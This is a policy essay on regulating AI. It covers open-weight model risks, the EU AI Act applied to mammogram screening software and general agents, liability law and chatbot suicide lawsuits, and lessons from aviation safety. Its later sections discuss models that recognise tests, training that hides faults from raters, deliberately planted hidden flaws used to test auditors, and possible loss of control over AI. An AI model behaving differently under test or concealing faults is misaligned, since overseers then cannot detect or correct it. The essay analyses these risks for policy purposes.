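Whether to regulate applications or models matters most for open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes. If safety depends almost entirely on the application, publishing a model is much like publishing a motor design. But a developer that discovers a dangerous capability after publication cannot recall the weights, and users can bypass the safeguards by training the model further, as *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 report on open-weight AI, points out. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a researcher who asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy does not say whether its instructions would have worked.

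The dispute became more urgent after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the world's most capable models, on 16 July 2026. Officials in Washington considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Eight days after the release, about 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter defending open weights, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*. Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*, reports that the letter had 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI but not Anthropic.

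The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also shared LeCun's view that models are safer when many people can examine them, since a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The full letter appears in GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI*.

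Dario Amodei replied in an Anthropic statement that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Both sides have commercial interests at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones.

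Whether openness favours defenders probably depends on the kind of attack. Ng argued that in computer security, defenders gain when flaws become easier to find, because they can fix them. He made an exception for unequal opponents, such as a hostile state attacking a regional bank. Narayanan and Kapoor judge risk by what a model adds to existing tools. In 2024 they rated the added risk from open models low for automated searches for software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The software estimate needs revisiting, because leading open-weight models are catching up. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that these models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. A well-funded company could use that time to find and fix flaws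 in its software with a closed model, but a small hospital might not be able to.

Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defending the public would take years even in the best case. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* recommends a downstream defence, controlling the physical steps of making a weapon, partly because it depends much less on whether models are open. If those steps require synthetic DNA, special equipment or controlled materials, governments can regulate their supply. Anderljung and colleagues also want DNA suppliers to screen orders for worrying sequences. These measures are worth having, but they would do little against an attacker who needed only common materials.

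Downstream defences also require money and effort, and the developer does not pay for most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these defences place a great burden on the rest of society. For example, people can no longer assume that a realistic video is authentic, and have to change how they judge what they see online. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should morally bear some of this burden, but see no legal way to make them do so.

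Rules on models have drawbacks too, including for open research. Ng argued in TIME that academics need open models to study advanced AI and find its problems, and that the expense of compliance would discourage companies from releasing them. One answer is to exempt smaller projects. Marcus noted that the strictest parts of SB 1047 did not apply to training runs costing less than $100 million, which exempted nearly all academic work. This protects researchers who train their own small models, but it does less for those who depend on a large company to release a capable one, including many of the academics Ng had in mind.

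A ban on dangerous open models would also be hard to enforce, though MacCarthy argues that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and that American law can reach those services. He compares such a ban to gun control, but the comparison is imperfect because anyone with the weights can copy them at almost no cost, and some models are small enough to run on a personal device. His argument is stronger for the largest models, which need specialised hardware.

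### What Anderljung and colleagues proposed

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues proposed rules for "frontier" models, which they defined as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They included models that *could* have such abilities because developers would have to take precautions before knowing whether a model had them. They accepted that the harm from an output may depend almost entirely on context, and that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. They wanted these rules to complement sector-specific rules, which they expected to miss some of the most severe risks.

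Their plan had three parts. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would develop safety standards, which could later become law. Developers would report to regulators on the models they were building, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. Finally, governments would enforce the standards, perhaps through fines or licences.

Regulators could require a licence to release a model widely, or even to develop one. Requiring a licence for development conflicts most directly with LeCun's wish to leave research free. Anderljung and colleagues defended the requirement by arguing that thieves could steal a model before its release. American law already requires special certification for test flights of experimental aircraft, and registration and inspections for laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens. But Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified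 only for the riskiest activities, and warned that applying it to the models of 2023 might be excessive.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested initially identifying frontier models by training compute, with a threshold of about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Narayanan and Kapoor called the number rather arbitrary, and Ng's horsepower argument applies to it as well. The threshold would not prove that a model is dangerous, but Anderljung and colleagues used it only to decide which models to examine, and wanted to add other criteria over time. They admitted that their definition was not yet precise enough for a law. They also warned that premature rules could become outdated, burden safety research and strengthen established companies.

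### Which harms belong at which level

Rules for applications suit harms that depend on the setting and that a regulator can trace to a company or person, such as a discriminatory loan decision or a misdiagnosis. The lender or hospital knows facts that the model's developer does not, and officials can test the product for its intended use. Phishing and disinformation should also be handled mainly through these rules, although a company that hosts a model can help by watching for suspicious accounts.

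Rules for models are better suited to capabilities that a few people could use to cause enormous harm, particularly if the weights are public. They are also needed for agents that can do damage during testing, when there is no application to regulate. Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, similarly argued in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it.

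The risk of cyberattacks depends on both the application and the model. Context matters, including a bank's defences and the attacker's intentions, but a model that can carry out most of an attack gives unskilled people an ability they previously lacked. The more of the attack a model can perform, the stronger the case for testing it before release.

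## What does product law already require of AI, and where does it stop?

LeCun told Nicholas Thompson that AI for medical diagnosis already goes through careful testing and needs official authorisation. This is largely true in the European Union, where software that checks mammograms for signs of breast cancer, for example, needs approval under medical device law. From August 2028, such software is also due to meet the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

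A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an independent assessment under a safety law listed in Annex I. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most diagnostic imaging software needs such an assessment under medical device law and is therefore high-risk.

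### Mammogram software under the AI Act

The maker first has to state the software's intended purpose. AI Act Explorer's *Recital 9* defines this as the use the maker intends, including its specific context and conditions, as described in the maker's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A maker might write that its software gives each screening mammogram a risk score and marks suspicious areas, to help radiologists decide whether to call a woman back. Every later step depends on this statement because it determines who will use the software, on which patients, and what counts as a mistake.

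The next requirement is risk management, which means the maker must identify the foreseeable risks of both intended use and predictable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. For mammogram software, these risks are fairly few. The software may miss a tumour or raise a false alarm. It may do worse on images from an unfamiliar scanner or on dense breast tissue, which looks white on an X-ray, as tumours do. Radiologists may also come to trust it too much, so its design must let them understand its limits and overrule it.

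The maker must then test the software against measures and thresholds it has chosen in advance to suit the intended purpose. The data must represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the software and the places where they will use it. The instructions must state how accurate the software is. The Act does not prescribe any particular kind of trial, but a large Swedish trial shows how good the evidence for an AI product can be.

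### What the Swedish trial measured

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared AI-supported screening with the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The study assigned women to the two groups at random. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had the usual kind. Lund University describes how the AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them.

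The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. Some are tumours the screening missed, and others grew quickly afterwards. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women against 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and they succeeded.

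Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that the screening itself detected, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Among women with extremely dense breasts, it was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer, so the gain did not come from raising more false alarms.

If 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women were 19.5% of the total, AI-supported screening detected about 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with about 5.0 for the usual method by the same calculation. AI therefore found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Some would have become dangerous later, while others might never have harmed the woman. The trial did not show whether fewer women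 died, and it tested one AI system in one country.

Even so, this is strong evidence for a product. The researchers knew what a correct answer was, could compare the software with an existing method, and could wait to see which women developed cancer. Further trials can settle most of the remaining doubts in the same way. The software, Transpara, was already on sale when the first women enrolled in 2021, so its maker had not needed a trial of this size to start selling it.

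### Approval and monitoring

Before selling the software, the maker needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. The notified body examines the maker's quality controls and technical documents, including test results. The AI Act's requirements are to become part of this assessment, which device law already requires. If the software passes, the maker signs a declaration that the software complies with the law, adds the CE mark, and can then sell it throughout the EU.

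After the sale, the maker must collect data on how the software performs, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw a faulty version. If the software starts to miss more tumours after a hospital buys new scanners, this monitoring should reveal it. A substantial change to the software requires a new assessment.

The AI Act's role in this process may shrink before it begins. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different section of Annex I. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the Act's high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission added them through further legislation. Mammogram software would still need approval under device law. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal when it voted on the reform on 3 December 2026,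 according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations and so has a commercial interest in independent testing, warned that reducing such testing and allowing exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

### The same steps for a general-purpose agent

Suppose a company instead sells an agent that can browse the web, write and run programs, and send messages for its user. The company could describe the agent's intended purpose as carrying out whatever computer tasks the user requests. That description gives no specific context and no way to tell what counts as a mistake.

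The company could list narrower purposes and forbid all others. If a hospital then used the agent to read mammograms, the AI Act would treat the hospital as the provider, with all the duties of a maker. The original company would have to supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, added fines for companies that fail to give this help. The arrangement makes sense when a hospital deliberately chooses a new use. It works less well when a manager asks an agent to deal with a full inbox and the agent begins ranking job applicants, because nobody has decided to use it for a high-risk purpose.

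The company can start on risk management by listing familiar dangers, such as leaking private data or deleting files, and adding safeguards against each. But it cannot complete the list, because the risks depend on what users ask for, which tools they connect and which methods the agent chooses.

Testing is the hardest step. The Swedish researchers could draw on women invited to screening, but there is no agreed population of tasks from which to draw a fair sample for testing an agent. The most serious failures may also be very rare. If a system completes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A perfect record on 53,000 tasks, about the number of women who had AI-supported screening in Sweden, would show only that failures occur less than about once in 18,000 tasks. An agent used worldwide might carry out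 a million tasks a day, so it could still fail more than 50 times daily. This calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the agent behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

An outside assessor would face the same problem, and the law often would not require one. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need assessment by a notified body. A company selling an agent to rank job applicants would assess its own product. The 2026 amendments include a code for notified bodies that want authorisation to assess "Agentic AI", which legislators classed as an emerging technology. The code identifies who may assess such systems but provides no assessment method.

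The company could therefore put a CE mark on its agent for a particular high-risk use, such as ranking applicants, but not for everything the agent might do. An agent with no high-risk use needs no CE mark under the Act. Monitoring after the sale is the step that suits an agent best, because a company that runs the agent on its own computers can record in detail what the agent does and withdraw it within minutes. A medical device company may have to contact hundreds of hospitals to withdraw a device.

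Supporters of product regulation can reply that these gaps are intentional, because the law needs to certify an agent only for uses that could seriously hurt someone. This works for loans, since a bank that wants an agent to decide on them can test it for that use. It doesn't work for an agent that breaks into another company's computers, because that harm does not belong to any use on the list.

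Legislators can also regulate general-purpose systems by specifying a harmful output instead of a use. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI that creates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. This approach requires legislators to know in advance which output they want to prevent. The European Parliament and Council also explained that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate such images.

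### The exclusions for research and testing

The AI Act excludes nearly all development from its scope through two exemptions in Article 2, which is reproduced in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). One covers systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model goes on the market or enters service.

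A university that builds an experimental mammogram reader and uses it only for research can rely on the exclusion for scientific purposes indefinitely. A company that plans to sell its reader can rely only on the exclusion for earlier work, which stops covering the software once it goes on sale. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt work as research, development and prototyping before release.

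AI Act Explorer reproduces the legislators' stated reasons for these exclusions, which are to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The legislators expressly included research aimed at making a product, so a secret commercial training run gets the same exemption from the high-risk rules as an academic experiment. LeCun has called OpenAI's work on GPT-4 product development, not research, but the exclusions cover both until OpenAI puts the result on the market or into service. The Act therefore exempts more work than his recommendation would under his own definition of research.

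The exclusion for earlier work does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A company may train its mammogram software on old images without following the high-risk rules, but it needs safeguards and often official permission before it tries an unfinished version on patients. The 2026 amendments extended the Act's arrangements for supervised real-world testing to medical devices. Other laws still apply during research. If an agent in a company's laboratory attacks an outside computer, the exclusion is no defence to a claim under hacking or negligence law.

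It is less clear whether the Act covers a company's use of its own system. The phrase "for own use" may cover it, and the legislators wrote that AI systems merely used to carry out research remain subject to the Act. A general coding agent would therefore not become exempt just because its developer's engineers used it to build the next model. Even if the Act applies, the developer may still have few duties under the high-risk rules, because writing software is not one of the high-risk uses. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models may cover some of this activity.

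### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules do not yet apply. The Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025, and the Parliament and Council adopted new dates in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first group of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
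| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

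Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the AI Act's requirements until their makers significantly change the design. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model, so a company could keep selling its 2027 mammogram software in 2029 without meeting those requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which probably includes software for screening programmes that public health services run. These delays weaken the claim that product law already has AI under control, though medical device law still applies in the meantime.

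### Liability for defective software in the EU

The AI Act leaves compensation for injured people to other laws. The most important is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which legislators passed in 2024 to replace rules from 1985. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market or into service after that date. The 1985 rules still govern older products.

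The revised directive settles a long-standing uncertainty by counting software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine, as a download or as an online service. An AI developer can therefore be liable in the same way as a car manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It also excludes pure information, such as the text of an e-book, so courts may have to decide whether harmful chatbot advice is more like bad information or a faulty product.

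A claimant does not have to show that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, the maker's instructions, and any ability the product has to learn after it goes on sale. A maker that still controls a product through updates can also be liable for defects that an update introduces, or for failing to supply a necessary security update.

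The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. If mammogram software misses a woman's tumour, the mistake alone would hardly prove a defect, since AI-supported screening missed nearly a fifth of cancers in the Swedish trial. She would have a better case if an update had made the software much less accurate on dense breasts. The maker may be the only one with the test results that show this, so the directive allows a court to order their disclosure once her claim is plausible.

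The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its connection to the injury, is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. These provisions address the difficulty of seeing inside an AI system and give developers a reason to keep good test records.

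Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not for discrimination, purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work. Hugging Face could not have used the directive to recover the cost of the July 2026 attack.

### Chatbot cases and laws in the United States

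The US Food and Drug Administration authorises medical AI, including mammogram software. But no federal law sets general safety requirements for chatbots, so families who blame a chatbot for a death have sued under state product liability law.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. The company argued that free speech law protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. No jury decided whether the app was defective,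 and other courts do not have to follow the ruling because it came from a trial court.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued in a California court in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam took his own life. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and that OpenAI had cut short safety testing of the underlying model, GPT-4o, to release it sooner. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. The testing allegation shows that a product liability case can examine what a developer did before release, but the court can do so only because OpenAI released the model and someone was allegedly hurt.

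California has since written some of these expectations into law. Its companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires companies to have procedures for preventing their chatbots from encouraging suicide and for directing users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be children that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A second law, AB 316, which will matter more as agents take on longer tasks, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

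In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a national law called the AI LEAD Act. It would define AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the federal attorney general sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. That would largely settle whether AI systems are products, which the Florida judge had to decide for a single app. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

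### Where product law stops

Nearly all these laws apply only to products. The revised EU directive lets a developer escape liability by showing that it never put the system on the market or into service, and the American cases concern apps that the public was already using. If an unreleased model causes harm during testing, the victims have to rely on more general laws. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may show how far those laws reach.

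Victims also have to identify a defect. An AI system that helps a criminal may be working as its developer designed it, and a court would have to decide whether the system should have refused. A developer can also avoid liability under the EU directive by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. The defence would be strongest for the new and unexpected abilities that worry critics most.

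The revised directive no longer lets member states cap some payments, as the 1985 one did, but compensation still cannot exceed what the company and its insurers can pay. If a developer worth $100 billion takes a one in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the developer can expect to pay at most $100 million, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. Liability would therefore give it only a hundredth of the appropriate incentive to be careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts could partly correct this by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where a much larger disaster had been possible. This would work only if a smaller accident happened first and a court recognised how much worse it could have been.

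Some harm, such as a death or the release of model weights, cannot be undone by compensation or a recall. Product law deals with such harm mainly by requiring approval before sale. This works for mammogram software because hospitals can go back to using two radiologists if the software performs poorly. If people lost control of an AI system, they might have no earlier arrangement to go back to.

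## Can advanced AI be made safe by iterative engineering, as aircraft were?

Yann LeCun expects engineers to keep advanced AI under control through iterative engineering, the method that made turbojets reliable. Engineers build a version and test it. When it fails, they look for the cause, change the design to remove it, and test the new version. They do not have to understand the technology fully at the start, because each failure shows them something they had overlooked.

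Every step of iterative engineering can go wrong. Tests may differ from real use in ways nobody notices, the evidence may be on the seabed, or engineers may fix something that did not cause the failure. De Havilland had all three problems with the Comet, the first jet airliner.

### What happened to the Comet

The British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, the year LeCun chose for his comparison. Nobody could have learned from Whittle's design how a jet airliner would fail. He first ran an engine in 1937. A German aircraft, the Heinkel He 178, made the first turbojet flight on 27 August 1939, and the Comet began the first passenger jet service, from London to Johannesburg, on 2 May 1952.

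The Comet flew about twice as high as most propeller airliners of its day, where the air is too thin to breathe, so it needed a highly pressurised cabin. The pressure stretched the fuselage on every flight. Repeated stretching can slowly crack metal, a process engineers call fatigue.

On 10 January 1954, a Comet airliner broke up in flight near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets. Most of the wreckage was still under water, so engineers had to guess at the cause. They thought fire was the most likely, made changes to guard against it and several other possible causes, and BOAC resumed flights on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The British government then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

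Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough put a complete Comet in a water tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. The fuselage tore open after the equivalent of 3,057 flights. The crack had started at the corner of an opening in the cabin wall, where the stress was much higher than the designers had calculated. The Navy had meanwhile recovered much of the Elba aircraft, whose fuselage had failed in a similar way after only 1,290 flights.

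De Havilland had tested for fatigue before the Comet entered service, and its test section had survived well over 10,000 simulated flights. But engineers had earlier loaded the same section to twice its normal pressure, which unintentionally made the metal around the openings more resistant to cracking. The aircraft that carried passengers had not been treated this way, so the test gave false reassurance.

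The company redesigned the fuselage with thicker metal and rounder openings, and the Comet 4 carried passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958. Other manufacturers applied the lessons of the investigation by testing whole fuselages for fatigue and designing them so that a single crack would not destroy the aircraft.

This history supports LeCun's claim that engineers can make a dangerous technology safe without foreseeing every fault. It also shows that they need to find the cause of a failure, since the first round of repairs did not prevent the second disaster. The investigators had time to find the cause because the government had stopped the flights. They could also trust that a fuselage in a tank would behave like one in the air. AI developers cannot assume that their models will behave the same way in testing and in use, because some models can recognise a test.

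### Why flying became so much safer

Commercial flying became about 39 times safer over five decades. According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of death each time a passenger boards a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk roughly halved every decade.

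Barnett and Reig Torra measured the fall but did not set out to explain it. Barnett suggests several causes, including better technology, extensive training, and the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. These causes are hard to separate. For example, one of the technologies he cites is the collision avoidance system, which warns pilots when another aircraft is too close. Engineers invented it, but Congress required every large airliner to carry one after a mid-air collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986.

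Differences between countries also suggest that better aircraft are only part of the explanation. Barnett and Reig Torra divided countries into three groups by safety record, and in 2018–2022 the risk per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the worst group as in the best. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because they used past safety to form the groups. Airlines in poorer countries often fly the same aircraft models as airlines in richer ones, so much of the gap probably comes from maintenance, training and supervision.

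Aviation investigators can also learn from dangerous situations that did not end in a crash, because since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. In the late 1990s the FAA set a target of cutting the fatality rate on scheduled American passenger flights by 80% by 2007. From 1994–1996 to 2007–2015, the risk of death per flight fell by about 95%.

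The aviation record is therefore good evidence for repeated improvement, but it does little to show that engineers can achieve it without regulators. LeCun supports official approval of products, so he does not claim that they can. He opposes regulation of research, but aviation law gives less support to that position.

### Rules for aircraft that nobody has sold

In the United States, a company that wants to fly a prototype needs an experimental certificate from the FAA. It must explain why and where it will fly. Test flights must stay over open water or thinly populated areas with little air traffic, and the aircraft may not carry paying passengers. Before airlines can put the aircraft into service, the company must show through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets detailed safety standards.

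Such rules are older than the jet engine. The US federal government began licensing aircraft and pilots under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, four years before the date of LeCun's imaginary question about turbojets. American jet makers were never free to fly whatever they liked, even before they had a product to sell.

Governments regulate test flights because a prototype can crash on people who are not the manufacturer's customers. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that can access outside computers during training. The aviation comparison supports LeCun's critics on this point, and Dario Amodei has used the comparison to argue for mandatory testing of advanced models.

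Aviation law restricts experimental aircraft less than airliners. An engineer needs no certificate to design an aircraft or test a model of it in a wind tunnel. A prototype does not have to be as safe as an airliner before its first flight, because the flight is partly meant to test how safe it is. For experiments, the law mainly limits how many people a failure could hurt. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule requiring developers to contain experimental systems and tell officials what they are testing. A ban on training any system until its developer had proved it safe would go far beyond what aviation law requires.

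It is also unclear which stage of AI development corresponds to a first flight. Pre-training resembles work in a factory, because the model only processes examples. Reinforcement learning can be more like flying, because the model may run programs and use other software while its developer is still training it.

Safety approval is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. AI developers do much of their own testing, so an AI certificate could have the same weakness. Developers also lack a settled standard to test against. OpenAI wants developers to write safety cases before they continue frontier training. In September 2026, it acknowledged that these would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of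 the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

### What the loop needs

Iterative engineering works only if people can see failures, survive them, learn from them about the next version, and repair the fault before many more failures occur. Aviation meets these conditions fairly well. A crash is hard to miss, and the rest of the world can still investigate it. Engineers who study metal fatigue in one fuselage learn about the next. Regulators can ground a whole fleet while engineers work on a repair.

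An example with invented numbers shows how much these conditions matter. The first version of a system has a 0.1 chance of a serious failure, and its developer makes one repair before each new version. If every repair halves the risk, the expected number of failures over all versions is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which adds up to 0.2. If most faults stay hidden, so that each repair removes only 5% of the remaining risk, the sum is 0.1 + 0.095 + 0.09025 and so on, which adds up to 2. In both cases, the total is the starting risk divided by the share of the remaining risk that each repair removes.

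The first developer needs seven repairs to bring the risk below 1 in 1,000, while the second needs 90. If the first developer released three versions for every repair it completed, its expected failures would triple to 0.6. If it learned nothing about the next version from the failures of the last, the risk would stay at 0.1 and failures would accumulate indefinitely.

So far this assumes people recover from every failure. Suppose instead that a small share of failures are irrecoverable, meaning nobody can undo the damage or try again.

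| How repairs work | Expected failures | Expected irrecoverable failures, if the share is 1% | Expected irrecoverable failures, if the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each repair halves the risk | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Each repair halves the risk, but three versions come out per repair | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Each repair removes 5% of the risk | 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

When these numbers are small, they are close to the probability of at least one irrecoverable failure. With hidden faults and a share of 1%, that probability is about 2%. An industry might accept two ordinary failures over the history of a product, but most people would consider a 2% chance of permanently losing control of AI far too high.

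The share of failures that are irrecoverable might also grow, since a more capable system could fail less often but do more damage when it did. If each version fails 5% less often than the last, but the share of its failures that are irrecoverable rises by 10%, the rate of irrecoverable failures goes up by about 4.5% with each version. The safety record would still keep improving, because ordinary failures would become rarer.

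LeCun and his critics could both accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about which row of the table describes AI and whether any AI failures would be irrecoverable.

### Why the loop might fail for AI

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, is the best-known account of how these conditions could fail. Wentworth agreed that iterative design works well in most technical fields. He reasoned that if it also works for AI, people will probably survive because they will see the problems and fix them, so researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on cases where it does not work. This part of his argument is about where to direct effort, and it would be sound even if such cases were unlikely.

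Wentworth's simplest example is a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers can earn the money by fixing faults or by making the software fail silently. Some faults disappear at first, and the rest become harder to find. He thought reinforcement learning from human feedback had the same defect. In this method, people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce highly rated ones. The training rewards good work, but also mistakes that the raters overlook. Wentworth called the method "uniquely terrible" because it makes the remaining problems less visible.

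Wentworth also worried that people might not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, and the design works perfectly. Nobody thinks to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, so nobody tests for this, and the plans are all over the internet before anyone finds out. Asking a second AI system for advice would help only if people could check the answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. One adviser warns of an explosion, another says the ceremony is harmless, and the lord knows too little chemistry to tell who is right.

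Leaded petrol is his historical example of a problem that appears too slowly. It made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test could not have revealed the effects of decades of exposure on a whole population. But workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, a year after the fuel went on sale, and several doctors objected to its use. The United States did not completely ban leaded petrol in road vehicles until 1996. The delay was therefore partly a failure to act on evidence, which better engineering tests alone would not have prevented.

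Wentworth's last difficulty is that trial and error is good at improving what people can measure quickly, which may not be what they want from AI. He quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who observed that trial and error can teach a system to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but not to help that person decide whether the candidate deserves the vote. Similarly, a system trained to reduce reported crime might discourage people from reporting crimes.

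These difficulties are real, but most are matters of degree. A developer that finds half of the hidden faults in its system is much better off than one that finds a twentieth. Researchers can also make some invisible problems testable, for example by deliberately training a model to have a hidden flaw and checking whether colleagues can find it. Wentworth shows that the loop can fail, but not how often it would fail for AI.

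Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can safely learn from mistakes only while an AI system is too weak to overpower people. In their view, methods developed on weak systems must work the first time on a system strong enough to overpower people, even though it will differ from its predecessors in at least that respect. If the methods fail, nobody will be left to improve them.

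Yudkowsky and Soares compare making advanced AI safe to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but usually cannot reach once something breaks. Space engineers sometimes succeed with only one attempt. The James Webb Space Telescope had 344 parts or steps whose failure could have ruined the mission, and it unfolded correctly after its launch in December 2021. But NASA understood the telescope's mechanisms in detail and had tested them for years, whereas AI developers do not fully understand how their own models work.

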